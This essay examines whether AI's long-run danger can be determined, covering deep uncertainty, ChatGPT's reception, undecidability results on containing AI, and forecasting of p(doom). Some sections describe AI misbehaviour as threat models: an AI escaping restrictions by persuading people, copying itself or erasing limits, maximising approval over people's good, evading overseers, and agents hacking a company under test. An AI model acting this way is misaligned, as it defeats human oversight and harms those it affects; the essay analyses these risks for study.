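# Whether the danger of AI can be determined, and how sudden advances change people's judgement of it

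## What it would mean to settle how dangerous AI is

Artificial intelligence (AI) may one day equal or surpass people at most intellectual work, and researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether that would end in catastrophe for humanity. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote as early as 1863 that machines would in time rule the world, and the mathematician Alan Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines would eventually take control. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described how a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, setting off an "intelligence explosion". In May 2023 hundreds of AI experts and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Others reject the worry, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who argues that a superintelligent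 machine would have no drive to preserve itself unless its builders gave it one.

This dispute confuses how dangerous AI is with how dangerous people think it is. Fear of AI can double in a year without AI becoming any more dangerous, and the danger can grow while nobody pays attention.

Long-run danger is the chance that advanced AI eventually causes human extinction or a comparably bad and lasting outcome, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody can overthrow because AI does its surveillance. The catastrophe might come abruptly, if a system far beyond human ability escaped control, or build up slowly through disruptions that weaken institutions until they fail. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can estimate the chance by counting past cases.

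Harms from present systems are different because people can count them. When OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, it warned that the program sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, showed bias and complied with some harmful requests. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked another company during a test. Systems could do a lot of this kind of harm without ever threatening humanity as a whole, and a clean record so far would be only weak evidence that a much more capable successor was safe. People disagree about whether today's failures are small-scale versions of catastrophic ones.

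### Three senses of "determinable"

A question is determinable if evidence or argument can settle it, but "can" has three meanings here, and they differ greatly in strength. A question is determinable *in principle* if some possible evidence or reasoning would settle it, whether or not anyone will ever have it. It is determinable *with present methods* if people could settle it using the tools and data they have now. It is determinable *well enough to act on* if what people know already supports a course of action, even though the question remains open.

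The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how much the first two senses can differ. For more than 160 years mathematicians had no method that would settle it, though a proof existed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). He wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A day later the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified the result. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement,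 and several separate checkers had accepted the proof.

Nobody has a procedure for settling whether the sentence "advanced AI will be catastrophic" is true. Experts would first have to define "advanced" and "catastrophic", and the resulting statement would be about future events, including what governments and companies choose to do.

However, a question can be impossible to answer even in principle and still be settled well enough to act on. Imagine a lottery that draws its numbers from the decay of radioactive atoms. On the standard reading of quantum physics, nothing determines in advance when an atom will decay, so no instrument could reveal today whether a given ticket will win next week. The ticket holder still knows not to quit their job, because it is enough to know that the odds of winning are one in many millions.

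How much a decision needs depends on what is at stake. Suppose that a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L*. On average it pays whenever the probability *p* of the loss satisfies

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*.

If the precaution costs a thousandth of the loss, the threshold is 0.1%, so someone who puts the danger at 2% and someone who puts it at 40% have no reason to disagree about taking it. If it costs a fifth of the loss, the threshold is 20%, and their estimates lead to opposite decisions. The same state of knowledge may therefore be good enough for deciding whether to pay for more safety research, but too poor for deciding whether to halt AI development. The formula is a simplification because it assumes that the precaution works completely, that its cost and the loss can be measured on one scale and, above all, that somebody can supply a value for *p*.

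### Known odds and deep uncertainty

The lottery is easy because its odds are known. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) points out that psychologists who study reasoning have mostly used similar problems, such as drawing balls from an urn or cards from a deck, where the experimenter knew the right probability and could measure how far each answer missed it. Critics object that uncertainty outside the laboratory often cannot be measured this way. Pilditch, who writes about using AI tools for planning and policy, names three sources of that uncertainty: missing data, measurement errors, and informants who lack expertise or cannot be trusted. These compound, since a person may also be unsure how unreliable an informant is. Some of them may be impossible to remove for a given prediction, an idea Pilditch traces to the economist John Maynard Keynes in 1921.

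Drawing a ball from an urn illustrates the difference between risk and deep uncertainty. If the urn holds 99 white balls and one black, the chance of drawing black is 1%, and a person facing that draw faces *risk* in the narrow sense. If nobody knows how many balls are black, the odds are unknown, but repeated draws will reveal them. If somebody may be changing the balls, only one draw is possible, and the players dispute how bad a black ball would be, more careful arithmetic does not help. This is *deep uncertainty*, in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the situation, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes.

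The long-run danger from AI has most of the features of deep uncertainty. People disagree about which model to use. Some treat AI as one more technology that societies will adapt to, as they did to electricity, and others treat it as something closer to a rival species. There are no records of past catastrophes from superhuman machines, and much of the information about the most capable systems comes from the companies that sell them. People still give numbers for the danger. These are subjective probabilities, which express how strongly a person believes something, whether or not the person used a method to arrive at them. That alone does not make them worthless, but they are a different kind of number from the 1% of the urn.

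### Timelines and conditional risk

A single figure for the danger of AI usually combines two judgements. The first is a *timeline*, a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Two forecasters may give dates decades apart because they have different levels in mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system at least as good as people at most or all intellectual tasks, while superintelligence means one that greatly exceeds them in almost every field. The second judgement is *conditional risk*, the probability of catastrophe if somebody builds highly capable AI.

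If the catastrophe in question requires such AI, the two multiply:

P(catastrophe from AI built by a given year) = P(highly capable AI by that year) × P(catastrophe, given such AI).

Suppose a person gives a 40% chance of highly capable AI by 2050 and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it comes. That person should put the danger from AI built by then at 4%. If an impressive new system leads them to raise the 40% to 80%, the total doubles to 8%, even though their opinion of how dangerous such AI would be has not changed. Someone else with the same starting estimates might also double the first number, but find the new system easier to control than expected and halve the conditional risk to 5%. Their total would stay at 4%, and a survey that asked only for the total would record no change of mind. Answers about the danger are therefore hard to interpret unless people give the two estimates separately.

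### Sudden advances and the case of ChatGPT

A sudden advance is an increase in what AI can do, or in what people can see it do, that comes faster than most observers expected. It can be a jump in capability, where a system does something no system could do before, or a jump in visibility, where people learn of abilities that already existed. Suddenness also depends on the observer, since an engineer may have been using an ability for a year before it surprises everyone else.

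ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, was mainly a jump in visibility. It is a chat window in front of a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word. OpenAI (2022) offered it free as a "research preview". The company had made it from a GPT-3.5 series model, which had finished training in early 2022, by training that model further on conversations and human preferences. People ranked alternative replies, a second model learned to predict the rankings, and OpenAI trained the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scored highly.

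ChatGPT was similar to models that software developers could already use. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who made it. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend), said that the same basic models had been open to developers for almost a year. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, said that ChatGPT's raw abilities on standard benchmarks did not differ substantially from those of its predecessors. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at the rival company Meta, had reasons to play ChatGPT down, but its makers agreed with him that the technology was not very new. Popular Science reported that he called the underlying techniques "not particularly innovative" and said that Google, Meta and half a dozen startups had very similar models.

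OpenAI's staff did not foresee the response to ChatGPT. Willison (2023) quotes a press account of their betting pool on how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000.

The best figures for what happened instead come from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard with access to OpenAI's records. ChatGPT had more than one million registered users by 5 December 2022, more than 100 million weekly users after one year and almost 350 million after two. By the end of July 2025 it had more than 700 million weekly users, nearly 10% of the world's adults. These are counts of accounts and devices, so they somewhat overstate the number of people. Weekly users had passed 1.2 billion by early December 2026, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item from DoNews that relays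 a Bloomberg report.

Earlier technologies spread more slowly than ChatGPT. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* extrapolates from their historical trend that a product launched in 2022 would take around ten years to be adopted, though this varies by some years depending on what share of the population counts as adoption. ChatGPT took just under two years to reach weekly use by 10% of the US population, and about six more months to reach 30%.

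Posts on Twitter also show the gap between capability and visibility. For *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues (2023) collected English-language posts about AI tools up to late March 2023, excluding those that used a tool's name in another sense, predated its release or probably came from bots. They kept about 237,000 posts that named GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT that had been out since June 2020, and about 1.75 million that named ChatGPT, which was less than four months old. Twitter's users are not representative of the general public, but that hardly explains why ChatGPT drew about seven times as many posts in a fraction of the time.

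The technology did change in November 2022. Liam Fedus, another of the makers whom Heaven interviewed, said that the added conversational data had a large positive effect, and Schulman said that the new system more readily inferred what a user wanted. People who could not write code could not use a model behind a programming interface, so ChatGPT greatly expanded what they could do with AI. Researchers who already used the older models learned much less from it about how far the technology had come.

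The release of ChatGPT was the first of several events that have figured in arguments about the danger of AI. Later ones include the release of GPT-4 (dated by Miyazaki and colleagues), the rapid growth of programming agents (noted by Chatterji and colleagues), and the mathematical results reported by Williams.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, the successor to the GPT-3.5 models |
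| 2025 | Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex, which carry out programming tasks on their own, spread quickly |
| May–July 2026 | Models prove able to break into real computer systems: OpenAI's agents, under test, hack the AI company Hugging Face |
| September 2026 | OpenAI releases a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow |
| 20 November 2026 | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announce a stronger Navier–Stokes solution; Alpöge, working with Claude, releases the proof of the Riemann hypothesis |

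The last entry is nearly the opposite of ChatGPT. No person or machine had proved the Riemann hypothesis before, so the jump in capability was plain. But the proof runs to 17 million lines, which Williams thinks is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Anyone with a browser could try ChatGPT and form an opinion within minutes, whereas almost everyone whose view of AI changed because of the Riemann proof has had to take the result on trust.

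## Mathematical arguments that the danger cannot be proved or disproved

Nobody has proved that advanced AI would or would not be catastrophic, in the way that Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and some researchers doubt that anyone will. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, argue that a mathematical model simple enough to analyse may be too simple to represent the danger. Others start from the theory of computation. Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can answer certain questions about computer programs, and whether a program is safe turns out to be one of them. Kovarik and colleagues are writing about present methods, which better mathematics might improve. Better mathematics would not remove Turing's limit, but that limit concerns a narrower question than whether AI will be catastrophic.

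### Models that leave the danger out

Nobody should run an experiment to find out whether AI causes human extinction. Even indirect evidence usually requires building more powerful AI, which adds to the danger if there is one. Kovarik and colleagues therefore look at what theory could show about the hypothesis that virtually any goal leads to human extinction if an AI pursues it to the extreme. They call this the weak version of "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", after the economists' rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people turn it into a target.

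The hypothesis is weak because it concerns only the limit of unlimited optimisation. It leaves open how much optimisation would be fatal and whether any real machine could manage that much, so a person could accept it and still expect real AI to be harmless. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether it is true. They set out a representative argument for it, which has four steps:

1. People will make mistakes when they try to specify what they value, because ideas such as "happiness" or "being alive" are very hard to translate into physics.
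2. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to disrupt its surroundings, since it can take almost anything apart for resources.
3. Extreme disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment. People would also resist, which gives the AI a reason to get rid of them first.
4. Restrictions will not hold a sufficiently powerful AI. It could act through people or institutions, build copies and tools, break the restrictions physically, or do something that nobody foresaw.

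To illustrate the last step, Kovarik and colleagues imagine a power-seeking robot that its owners keep because it can answer questions such as how to cure cancer. The owners draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot could promise someone control of the Earth if they follow its instructions, upload its code to a nearby computer, or rub out the chalk.

A critic could attack any of the steps. The obvious objection to the first is that people don't have to get the goal right at the first attempt, because they can keep correcting the AI. Kovarik and colleagues answer that the AI can end up pursuing the correction process itself as its target. For example, an AI that people continually train on their approval may end up maximising approval rather than doing what is good for them. That answer is plausible but no more rigorous than the argument it defends, so the next question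 is whether a formal model could settle the matter.

They use a story about a rocket to explain what such a model would need. Alice has built a rocket, pointed it at the Moon and expects it to land there. Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. To test Bob's argument, Alice and Bob need a model in which the rocket points in some direction, the Moon moves and the journey takes time, but the model need not be good enough to predict the flight. In a drawing with a stationary Moon, the rocket hits its target, but this doesn't answer Bob's argument because the drawing leaves out the Moon's motion. Even a drawing with a moving Moon may be inadequate, for instance if it omits the Moon's diameter.

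Kovarik and colleagues treat the argument about AI in the same way and derive one condition from each step. They also require that the designer tried to make the model resemble reality. Chess meets that condition as a model of the board game but not as a model of a medieval war. Finally, an outstanding team of experts must be able to solve the model.

A grid world, a toy environment common in AI research, shows how the conditions work. A program moves around a board one square at a time and collects points. Suppose one square holds a button that kills everybody.

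| What the model needs | Why | The grid world with a button |
|---|---|---|
| A designer who tried to make it resemble reality | Otherwise it is informative only about an invented world | No: the designer added the button to make a point |
| Human concerns that consist of smaller parts | Step 1: such concerns are hard to specify | No: "everybody dies" is a single labelled square |
| Surroundings that the AI can take apart | Step 2: disruption yields resources | No: the squares never change |
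| An outcome that stands for extinction | Step 3: disruption kills everyone | Yes: the button |
| At least one way round restrictions | Step 4: restrictions fail | No: the program has nobody to persuade and no means of copying itself, the designer knows every effect, and the rules lie outside the board |
| Experts can find a near-optimal strategy for each goal and prove that it is near-optimal | Without this, nobody can reason about the model rigorously | Yes: on a small board a computer finds the best route at once |

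The designer of this world can make the program safe by deducting a million points for stepping on the button. This works only because the world contains a square labelled "everybody dies", and reality has no such label to attach a penalty to. A serious model of the problem must therefore represent people as made of smaller parts and let the program take things apart, which quickly makes the model large. On a ten-by-ten board, the program can be in 100 positions. If it can also destroy squares, so that each is either intact or gone, there are 100 × 2¹⁰⁰ possible situations, or about 10³².

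The real world is at the far end of this scale, since it meets every condition except that experts can solve it. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction from AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods" because the theory would be too hard and the experiments would involve building the dangerous AI.

Kovarik and colleagues present this as a conjecture. They do not prove that the conditions are incompatible, and a large number of situations does not by itself rule out a proof. Mathematicians sometimes learn something about the best strategy without finding it. In the board game Hex, a short argument shows that the first player can always force a win, though on large boards nobody knows how. A similar argument might show that all good strategies for an AI share some dangerous feature, or that none of them do. Kovarik and colleagues suggest dividing the question into parts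 that simpler models could handle.

The argument also covers only an AI that pursues goals its designers did not intend. It leaves out deliberate misuse and the slow failure of institutions, although Kovarik and colleagues expect slow failure to be just as hard to study formally. When Kovarik posted *Extinction Risks from AI* online, a reader objected that literal extinction was an odd outcome to study, because it could depend on things like whether aliens would pay an AI to preserve human minds. Kovarik replied that the aim was to find which properties a model must have, and that this did not depend much on the exact outcome.

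In the same post, Kovarik argued that even if the hypothesis were true, researchers in AI and computer science would probably not have found evidence of it with their usual methods. By this reasoning, the lack of a proof of danger is only weak evidence of safety, and the lack of a proof of safety is only weak evidence of danger, since a proof would be hard to find either way.

### No procedure can check every program

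The argument from computability builds on Turing's result about the *halting problem*, which is a simpler question than safety. Turing proved that no checker can always tell whether a program will finish or run forever. Suppose such a checker existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite of the verdict, looping forever if the verdict is "finishes" and stopping if the verdict is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about this program whichever verdict it gave, so no such checker can exist.

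Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, carry the result over to harm. Take any program *T* that is harmless in itself, and add a harmful action after its last step. The combined program does harm exactly when *T* finishes:

(run *T*, then do harm) is harmful ⇔ *T* finishes.

A checker that could always recognise harmful programs could therefore also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. No such checker exists.

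Rice's theorem, which the mathematician H. G. Rice published in 1953, applies to every yes-or-no property of what a program does that some programs have and others lack. Properties of the code itself, such as its length, are excluded. For any property the theorem covers, no procedure gives the right answer for every program. If harm can be defined exactly, "never harms anyone" is such a property, because a program that stops immediately has it and a program that fires a missile at a city does not. Hence no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it is safe.

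Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that decides correctly for every program, so a checker could still be right about billions of programs and refuse to answer about the rest. Alfonseca and colleagues nevertheless conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence, even in principle. They assume that such a machine could run any program on an input as complicated as the state of the world. They acknowledge that engineers prove the correctness of restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but think the restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics and climate change. That last claim is a judgement about engineering that no theorem supports.

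### Systems that rewrite themselves, and gatekeepers that read code

Two papers from 2026 extend the argument. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) assumes an AGI that can carry out any computation and rewrite its own code without limit. Gumbau Mezquita shows that even if somebody has verified the present version, no algorithm can determine in general whether the next version will also be safe. Whether a program keeps its safety status through the next rewrite is itself a property of what the program does, so Rice's theorem applies to it as well. A second AGI supervising the first would not help, because it would need the same powers and would be just as hard to verify.

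The proof assumes that rewriting sometimes turns a safe program into an unsafe one, which is reasonable. It also assumes that the new version's behaviour depends only on the old version's behaviour, not on its code. Real self-modification would probably violate this second assumption, because a system that edits its code may treat two programs differently even if they behave identically.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a lasting certificate of safety is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it does. This goes further than the theorem, which rules out only a method that works for all self-modifying systems. Designers could still build a particular system that accepts a change only when it comes with a machine-checked proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such designs and their main drawback, that the system has to pass up some safe actions because the proofs would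 be too complex. This drawback may be serious, but it does not make a lasting certificate impossible.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies a case closer to current practice, in which an AI assistant writes small programs and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether it may run. A program must never perform a forbidden action (which Pérez-Acle calls opening the safe), its published output must not depend on a secret, and it must eventually answer every request. Ideally, the gatekeeper would have one rulebook that covers all permitted programs and another that covers all forbidden ones, with finite, machine-checkable evidence for each verdict.

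For each of the three rules, Pérez-Acle proves that no such pair of rulebooks exists. With the forbidden action, only a violation always leaves conclusive evidence. If a program opens the safe, a record of the run proves it, but no record of a finite run proves that the safe will stay shut, and no other kind of evidence can prove this for every program that never opens it. With the other two rules, neither obedience nor violation always leaves conclusive evidence, since a customer who is still waiting, for example, may get an answer in the next minute or never.

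One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program a few lines long that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Anybody can read the code and see what it does, but the program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Nobody has proved the conjecture, although it has no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸.

The result depends on three assumptions: the assistant writes in a language that can express any computation, with no fixed limit on running time; the rules concern what a program visibly does; and every verdict rests on evidence that a machine can check. Gatekeepers already in use avoid the result by accepting a limitation. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, admits only programs that it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones. The cryptocurrency network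 Ethereum limits how much computation each transaction may use.

A time limit makes all these questions decidable, since the gatekeeper can run the program until time is up. But a checker that is always right must sometimes take about as long as the full run, because a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts.

### Programs that people can check

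In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept Rice's theorem but argue that it does not make safe AI impossible. The theorem concerns arbitrary programs, and engineers can choose which programs to build. They propose starting from a finite set of parts that have been proved to have the desired property, and combining them only in ways that preserve it. This method can produce infinitely many systems, all of which have the property.

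Their main example is a guarantee that a system will stop. A neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input, so it always finishes. When a system is certain to finish, a second program, the judge, can inspect each output and replace any it rejects with a harmless default. The combined system then never produces an output the judge would reject, and nobody has to analyse the network itself.

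A system with loops can lose the guarantee. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and might never produce the token that ends it, so developers set a maximum length. An agent runs the model inside another loop of planning and acting, which also needs a limit. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the system into a final state after a certain number of steps.

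Melo and colleagues also say that stopping makes a system's alignment decidable but does not make the system aligned. The guarantee can be no better than the judge that checks the output. In one of their examples, the judge would only have to check that a number lies between 0 and 1, which is easy. A judge of long-run danger would have to work out what an output will lead to once people act on it, and would need an exact definition of catastrophe. The first step of the argument that Kovarik and colleagues analyse has the same difficulty. Melo and colleagues avoid Rice's theorem, but they still face the problem of specifying what people want.

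Gumbau Mezquita objects that restricting AI to finite machines fails for another reason. The mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot published a theorem in 1950 showing that no procedure can decide whether a property holds in all possible finite settings, and a self-modifying system might turn itself into any of them. But Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can decide whether the property holds for any one fixed finite system. That is enough for the systems Melo and colleagues actually build, provided those systems cannot rewrite themselves beyond the approved parts.

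Undecidability means that no single method answers every question in an infinite family, but people can still answer any particular one by whatever method works. This difference between all programs and one program is easy to overlook. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), for example, concludes from the theorems of Turing and the logician Kurt Gödel that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably.

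No single procedure can decide for every program whether it stops, but the question has been settled for many very small ones. A Turing machine is a minimal computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, and its program consists of a number of states. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) decided whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines stops, in a proof that a computer checked. The longest-running machine that stops does so after 47,176,870 steps. Alfonseca and colleagues had used the same family of machines in 2016 to illustrate how hard containment would be, when about 40 of them were still unresolved. The result is encouraging in principle but less so for engineering, because it was the first new one of its kind in over 40 years and a five-state machine is far simpler than a language model.

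Even for a single program, safety can be impossible to prove from a particular set of axioms. Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Imagine a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics and does harm only if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program is safe, but nobody can prove that from those axioms alone. Nobody has shown that the safety of a real AI system depends on a question like this.

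### Finite, but far too large

Real computers have finite memory, so every question about what they will do has an answer that exhaustive search would find in principle. The numbers make this almost worthless in practice. Take a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and consider only prompts that are exactly 1,000 tokens long. Each position can hold any of the 50,000 tokens, so the number of prompts is

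50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁶⁹⁹.

Gumbau Mezquita puts the number of chess positions at about 10⁴⁴ and considers even that too many for any possible search. A computer that tested a billion billion prompts every second would need about 10⁴⁶⁶³ times the present age of the universe to test the whole list. Melo and colleagues call exhaustive checking "decidable, though intractable" and suggest a limit of something like 2⁸⁰ steps for a tractable check. At one step per prompt, that would be enough to test every prompt of five tokens, but not every prompt of six.

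Developers instead try a tiny sample of prompts. A proof can cover any number of cases at once. For example, if a program contains no instruction that could delete a file, we know it will never delete one without testing it on every input. For neural networks, Melo and colleagues point to a method that divides the possible inputs into regions where the network behaves in a simple, linear way, so that a checker can verify a whole region at once. Pérez-Acle's result on time limits means that no shortcut can be both fast and right for every program, but one might work for a particular network. It is therefore possible in principle to determine whether a given model ever produces a forbidden output, but present methods can do this only for small systems or simple properties.

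### How likely harm is

These theorems concern the worst case. They show that for any checker there is some program it gets wrong or cannot settle, but they don't give the probability of this happening. To measure how often ordinary programs cause such trouble, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short programs at random. Only 1.6% ever performed the forbidden action, and those usually did so within the first few steps. A test that ran each program for eight steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, but a test of 128 steps missed none, excluding programs whose status Pérez-Acle could not establish.

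Pérez-Acle warns that these rates do not carry over to real AI agents, which are nothing like random strings of instructions. Still, the experiment suggests that the theorems' practical importance depends on whether AI systems work against the people who check them, because the programs that defeat a checker in the proofs are built to defeat it. If future systems have no such tendency, the impossible cases may hardly ever come up, but they become much more relevant if some systems learn to anticipate and evade their overseers. Whether any will is an empirical question.

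Gumbau Mezquita likewise states that the results do not show self-modifying systems to be unsafe. Rice's theorem holds whether the chance of catastrophe is one in a million or nine in ten, so learning the theorem is no reason to change an estimate of that chance. The exception is a person who was confident because they hoped somebody would invent a universal safety checker, and who should now be less confident. Everyone else still needs a value for *p*, the probability of the loss, before they can compare it with the cost of a precaution, and they cannot get that value from the theory of computation.

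## Whether a probability can be put on long-run danger

People who work on AI often state the long-run danger as a percentage, which they call "p(doom)". According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), no standard method exists for calculating it, and "doom" can mean extinction, permanent human disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation. A figure has to come from past cases, a model of how the catastrophe would happen, or personal judgement.

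In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no present method can estimate this risk reliably enough to guide policy. They do not object in principle to giving a probability for a unique event, and they think such forecasts may help companies. They hold governments to a higher standard because a state that restricts people's freedom must justify doing so, and a number alone is not a justification. A minister told that there was an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years would ask for the evidence before acting.

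### Past cases and physical models

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Such a set of past cases is called a *reference class*. No reference class is uniquely correct, but for car accidents the choice matters little. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that different data sets might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice matters more for political events. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, a forecaster could have compared it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions, and each comparison would have given a different estimate.

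People have proposed estimating the probability of human extinction caused by AI from the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know. They concede that AI extinction differs from more predictable events only in degree, since every new event differs somewhat from past ones.

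Scientists can make a well-founded estimate of the risk from asteroid impacts, even though, as with AI, they have no past cases of human extinction to count. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency of impacts depends on their energy, which lets them extrapolate to impacts larger than any they have observed. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions about physics to estimate how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Combining the two estimates gives the risk of a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor say that this works only because the system is purely physical, whereas a catastrophe from AI depends on future inventions and on what companies and governments do.

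Extrapolation becomes much less reliable once people are involved. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, uses the example of terrorism. Researchers have compiled more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years, and deadlier attacks are rarer, following a regular curve. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this seriously. The death tolls in the data vary by a factor of about a thousand, and the extrapolation extends the curve by a further factor of ten million. If the curve bent downwards very slightly, the answer could be a thousand times lower. AI has killed far fewer people than terrorism has, and a curve fitted to those deaths would describe present systems rather than the ones people fear.

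A reliable theory could make up for the lack of past cases, as it partly does for asteroids. Several researchers have tried to predict what AGI will require by assuming that it needs about as much computation as the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption much weaker than those behind the asteroid estimate. Even if it were right, it would only help predict when AGI will arrive. Theorists trying to estimate the conditional risk face the difficulty Kovarik and colleagues described, that a model simple enough to solve may leave out the danger.

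### The persuasion tournament

That leaves subjective probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor think the best attempt to collect them was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its participants were AI experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. For several months they gave probabilities, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another, and the organisers paid them for persuading others. The organisers also rewarded them for predicting one another's forecasts, because nobody could be rewarded for correctly forecasting human extinction after it happened.

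The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The median expert put the danger about eight times as high as the median superforecaster did. After months of argument, the estimate of an expert at the upper quartile was still at least 100 times that of a superforecaster at the lower quartile. The organisers reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

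Narayanan and Kapoor also read the reasons participants gave. Some imagined an AI persuading the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or accidentally killing everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Others thought an AI might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they do not think it draws on knowledge that other people lack.

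The Forecasting Research Institute then studied the disagreement itself. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that recruited 22 generalist forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about the danger over the next century. Narayanan and Kapoor report that many of the disagreements rested on differences of worldview that go beyond AI. This would explain why the tournament changed so few people's minds. A conversation can resolve a disagreement that exists because one person has read something the other has not. But if two people disagree about how fast societies usually change, new facts about AI may not help much, because each will interpret the facts differently.

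One of the Institute's experiments suggests that some of these numbers reflect how the question is asked more than what people believe. The Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. titotal attributes the difference to anchoring, the tendency of uncertain estimates to stay close to whatever number a person has just seen. People may lean towards numbers above 1% when asked for a percentage, and towards tiny ones after seeing the odds for lotteries and lightning. The experiment tested members of the public, so it does not show that experts' answers would shift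 as far, but it is a good reason to be careful with any figure from people who have not thought about the question for long.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Forecasting has close ties to effective altruism, a movement much concerned with such risks. They say there are also reasons forecasters might underestimate the danger, but set these aside because, in their view, people who want governments to restrict AI bear the burden of proof. That is a defensible political view, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

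### Whether a track record could help

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record is no substitute for justifying a probability when the event is rare, because a forecaster who habitually exaggerates small risks can still do well on ordinary questions.

Forecasters measure accuracy with scoring rules. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 1% forecast for an event that does not happen gets a penalty of 0.01² = 0.0001. The *logarithmic score* depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The penalty is infinite if a forecaster gives 0% to an event that then occurs, but a forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million gets a penalty of only about 0.01 each time the event does not occur.

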